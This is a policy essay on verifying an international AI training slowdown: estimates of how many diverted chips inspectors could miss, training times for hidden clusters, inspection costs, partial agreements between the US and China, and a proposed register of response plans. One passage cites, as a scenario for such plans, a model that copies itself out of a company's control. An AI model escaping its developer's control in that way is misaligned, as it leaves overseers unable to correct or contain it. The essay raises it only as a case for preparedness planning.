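Some of these checks take little effort. Suppose a company secretly diverts 1 per cent of the chips in a declared data centre, and an inspector sends messages to 300 chips chosen at random. There is a 95 per cent chance that at least one of them has been diverted. The inspector learns only whether each chip is busy, so the check doesn't expose the company's secrets. But this method can't find chips in an undeclared building.

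AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes stationing inspectors in laboratories and data centres. They could examine hardware, question staff and direct AI agents to search company records, which the article says would make an unapproved run "extremely difficult" to hide. This is plausible at the sites where inspectors work, but a government would learn less about sites its rival hasn't disclosed.

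Inspectors would be affordable. Ten at each of 200 large sites, at the $400,000 a year assumed earlier for auditors, would cost $800 million a year. That is about 0.3 per cent of the $250 billion that ten million AI chips would cost at an assumed $25,000 each. Intelligence work would add to the total, which, judging by Gan's model, would grow with computing power. Even so, enforcement would probably cost far less than the value of the benefits people forgo during a slowdown.

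### What a hidden 1 per cent could do

Suppose the world has ten million chips as fast as Nvidia's H100, and inspectors miss 1 per cent of them. An H100 can carry out about 10^15 operations a second. If training uses 40 per cent of that, the 100,000 hidden chips would together perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second. They would finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

| Size of the run, in operations | Time needed by 100,000 hidden chips | Hidden chips that could finish it in a year |
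|---|---|---|
| 10^24, the treaty's limit | 7 hours | 79 |
| 10^25, the EU's threshold | 2.9 days | 790 |
| 10^26, California's threshold | 29 days | 7,900 |
| 10^27 | 289 days | 79,000 |

To rule out a secret run of 10^26 operations within a year, inspectors would have to find all but 7,900 of the ten million chips, or 99.92 per cent. For a run of 10^24, they would have to find all but 79, which fit into ten ordinary servers. Power monitoring helps much more with large clusters than with small ones. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, which is hard to hide, while 7,900 need less than 6. A limit of 10^24 would therefore bind developers that declare their chips but do little to stop a government determined to hide some.

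The limit still affects how quickly that government could do harm, because the government could secretly continue training a legally trained model. Suppose models become dangerous at 10^26 operations.

| Legal limit | Time the hidden chips need to get from there to 10^26 |
|---|---|
| 9 × 10^25 | 2.9 days |
| 5 × 10^25 | 14 days |
| 10^25 | 26 days |
| 10^24 | 29 days |

A limit just below the dangerous level leaves inspectors almost no time to react. Lowering it to 10^25 gives them more than three extra weeks. Lowering it again to 10^24 adds less than three days and bans a wide range of models that people might want. The lower limit also makes cheating more rewarding, because in a year the hidden chips could complete a run about 1,300 times as large as the largest legal one, compared with about 130 times under a limit of 10^25.

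Negotiators don't know how much training compute it takes to make a dangerous model. If they knew the danger began at 10^26 FLOP, they should set the limit at around 10^25 and spend their money on finding hidden chips. But if the danger begins at 10^25, a limit of 10^25 would let everyone train dangerous models, including developers who comply. The low limit in MIRI's draft is therefore more useful for guarding against a misjudgment of where the danger begins than for protecting against hidden chips.

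Progress in training methods makes all these figures worse. If the operations needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, as in an earlier example, then after three years a run that now takes the hidden chips 29 days would take them about one day. Inspectors who could barely keep up at the start would soon be too slow. That supports the treaty's ban on research, but inspectors would find this part of the treaty the hardest to check, because a few people with a whiteboard can start work on a new training method.

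The 1 per cent figure is a guess, but governments could measure the actual rate. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) describes the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The experiment helped the two countries make progress on arms control. The United States and China could run a similar test, in which each hides a few hundred chips and lets the other's inspectors search for them. They would learn what share of hidden chips inspectors miss before either country had to rely on that figure.

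### How much time an incomplete agreement buys

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, another country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

Slowing down instead of stopping doesn't avoid this limit. If American developers halved their speed while Chinese developers kept theirs, a six-month lead would last twelve months. The Americans would do six months' work in that time, so they would gain six extra months, the same as if they had stopped. A leader acting alone can gain about as much time as its lead, or somewhat more if its followers rely on copying its models.

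People who disagree about partial agreements often disagree about how much time safety needs. Amodei thinks a year or two would be very valuable, and an agreement between two countries might provide it. Scher and colleagues think the work may take decades and that a two-year delay would only postpone the disaster, so they think everyone must take part. If the work is as hard as they believe, they are right that a treaty should state what safety requires and build enforcement to match. If negotiators weakened the treaty to suit the available inspectors, the main danger would remain.

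*America First* asks whether the United States could slow down without China, on the grounds that only the United States can produce a frontier model. Amodei, too, thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules hardly affect the race. That is plausible for testing and disclosure, which cost little compared with training, but a slowdown deliberately uses up the lead.

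Amodei would protect the lead by keeping advanced chips from China, which conflicts with the most promising way of getting China to comply. Belfield's plan would reward countries for joining by letting them import chips, but only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. A country that can't buy the chips whatever it does has no such reason to admit inspectors. The United States may have good military grounds for its export controls, but it can't offer China chips as an incentive if it plans to deny them permanently.

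China already requires AI models to be registered and tested, and it has built this system without dramatically slowing innovation (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Under an agreement to test models before release, China would need fewer new rules and institutions than the United States, where Trump's June order disclaimed any power to require such testing.

### Agreements that survive defection

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, expects some prevention to fail and argues that companies and governments have planned far too little for how they would respond together. Preparation burdens whoever does it but benefits everyone, so each waits for the others. He would like strong institutions that verify and enforce promises. Where these don't exist, he thinks we should judge an arrangement by whether it improves on present coordination rather than whether it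 guarantees anything.

He also gives a reason to doubt that countries will agree on a limit. In experiments modelled on climate change, groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a disaster. When the players didn't know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among those who wanted it. Countries negotiating a limit on AI would be in a similar position, since nobody can tell them how many operations are too many.

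Mengesha proposes a public register of plans. Officials would describe scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's control. Each developer, cloud provider and government agency would then file what it would do and what would trigger the action. A developer might promise to suspend training of similar models for a month. It would put up a bond and lose the money if the trigger occurred and it did nothing. Companies with good plans could get lighter regulation or access to public computing power. Because each company would file its own plan with an official body, the register would probably carry less antitrust risk than a private agreement to pause.

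The register would work with five participants or three, and each participant would learn something useful from the others' plans. But it needs enforcement too. Someone has to decide whether the trigger has occurred, and the bond has to be worth more to the developer than the delay would cost. Companies also like to keep their options open, as Mengesha acknowledges, so they may file plans that promise very little, as California's law allows in their frameworks.

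His argument is strongest for measures that do some good even if few people adopt them, such as the incident hotline with China. If each country reports only half of its incidents, the other still learns of that half, whereas a ban on training loses most of its value once either country secretly trains a dangerous model.
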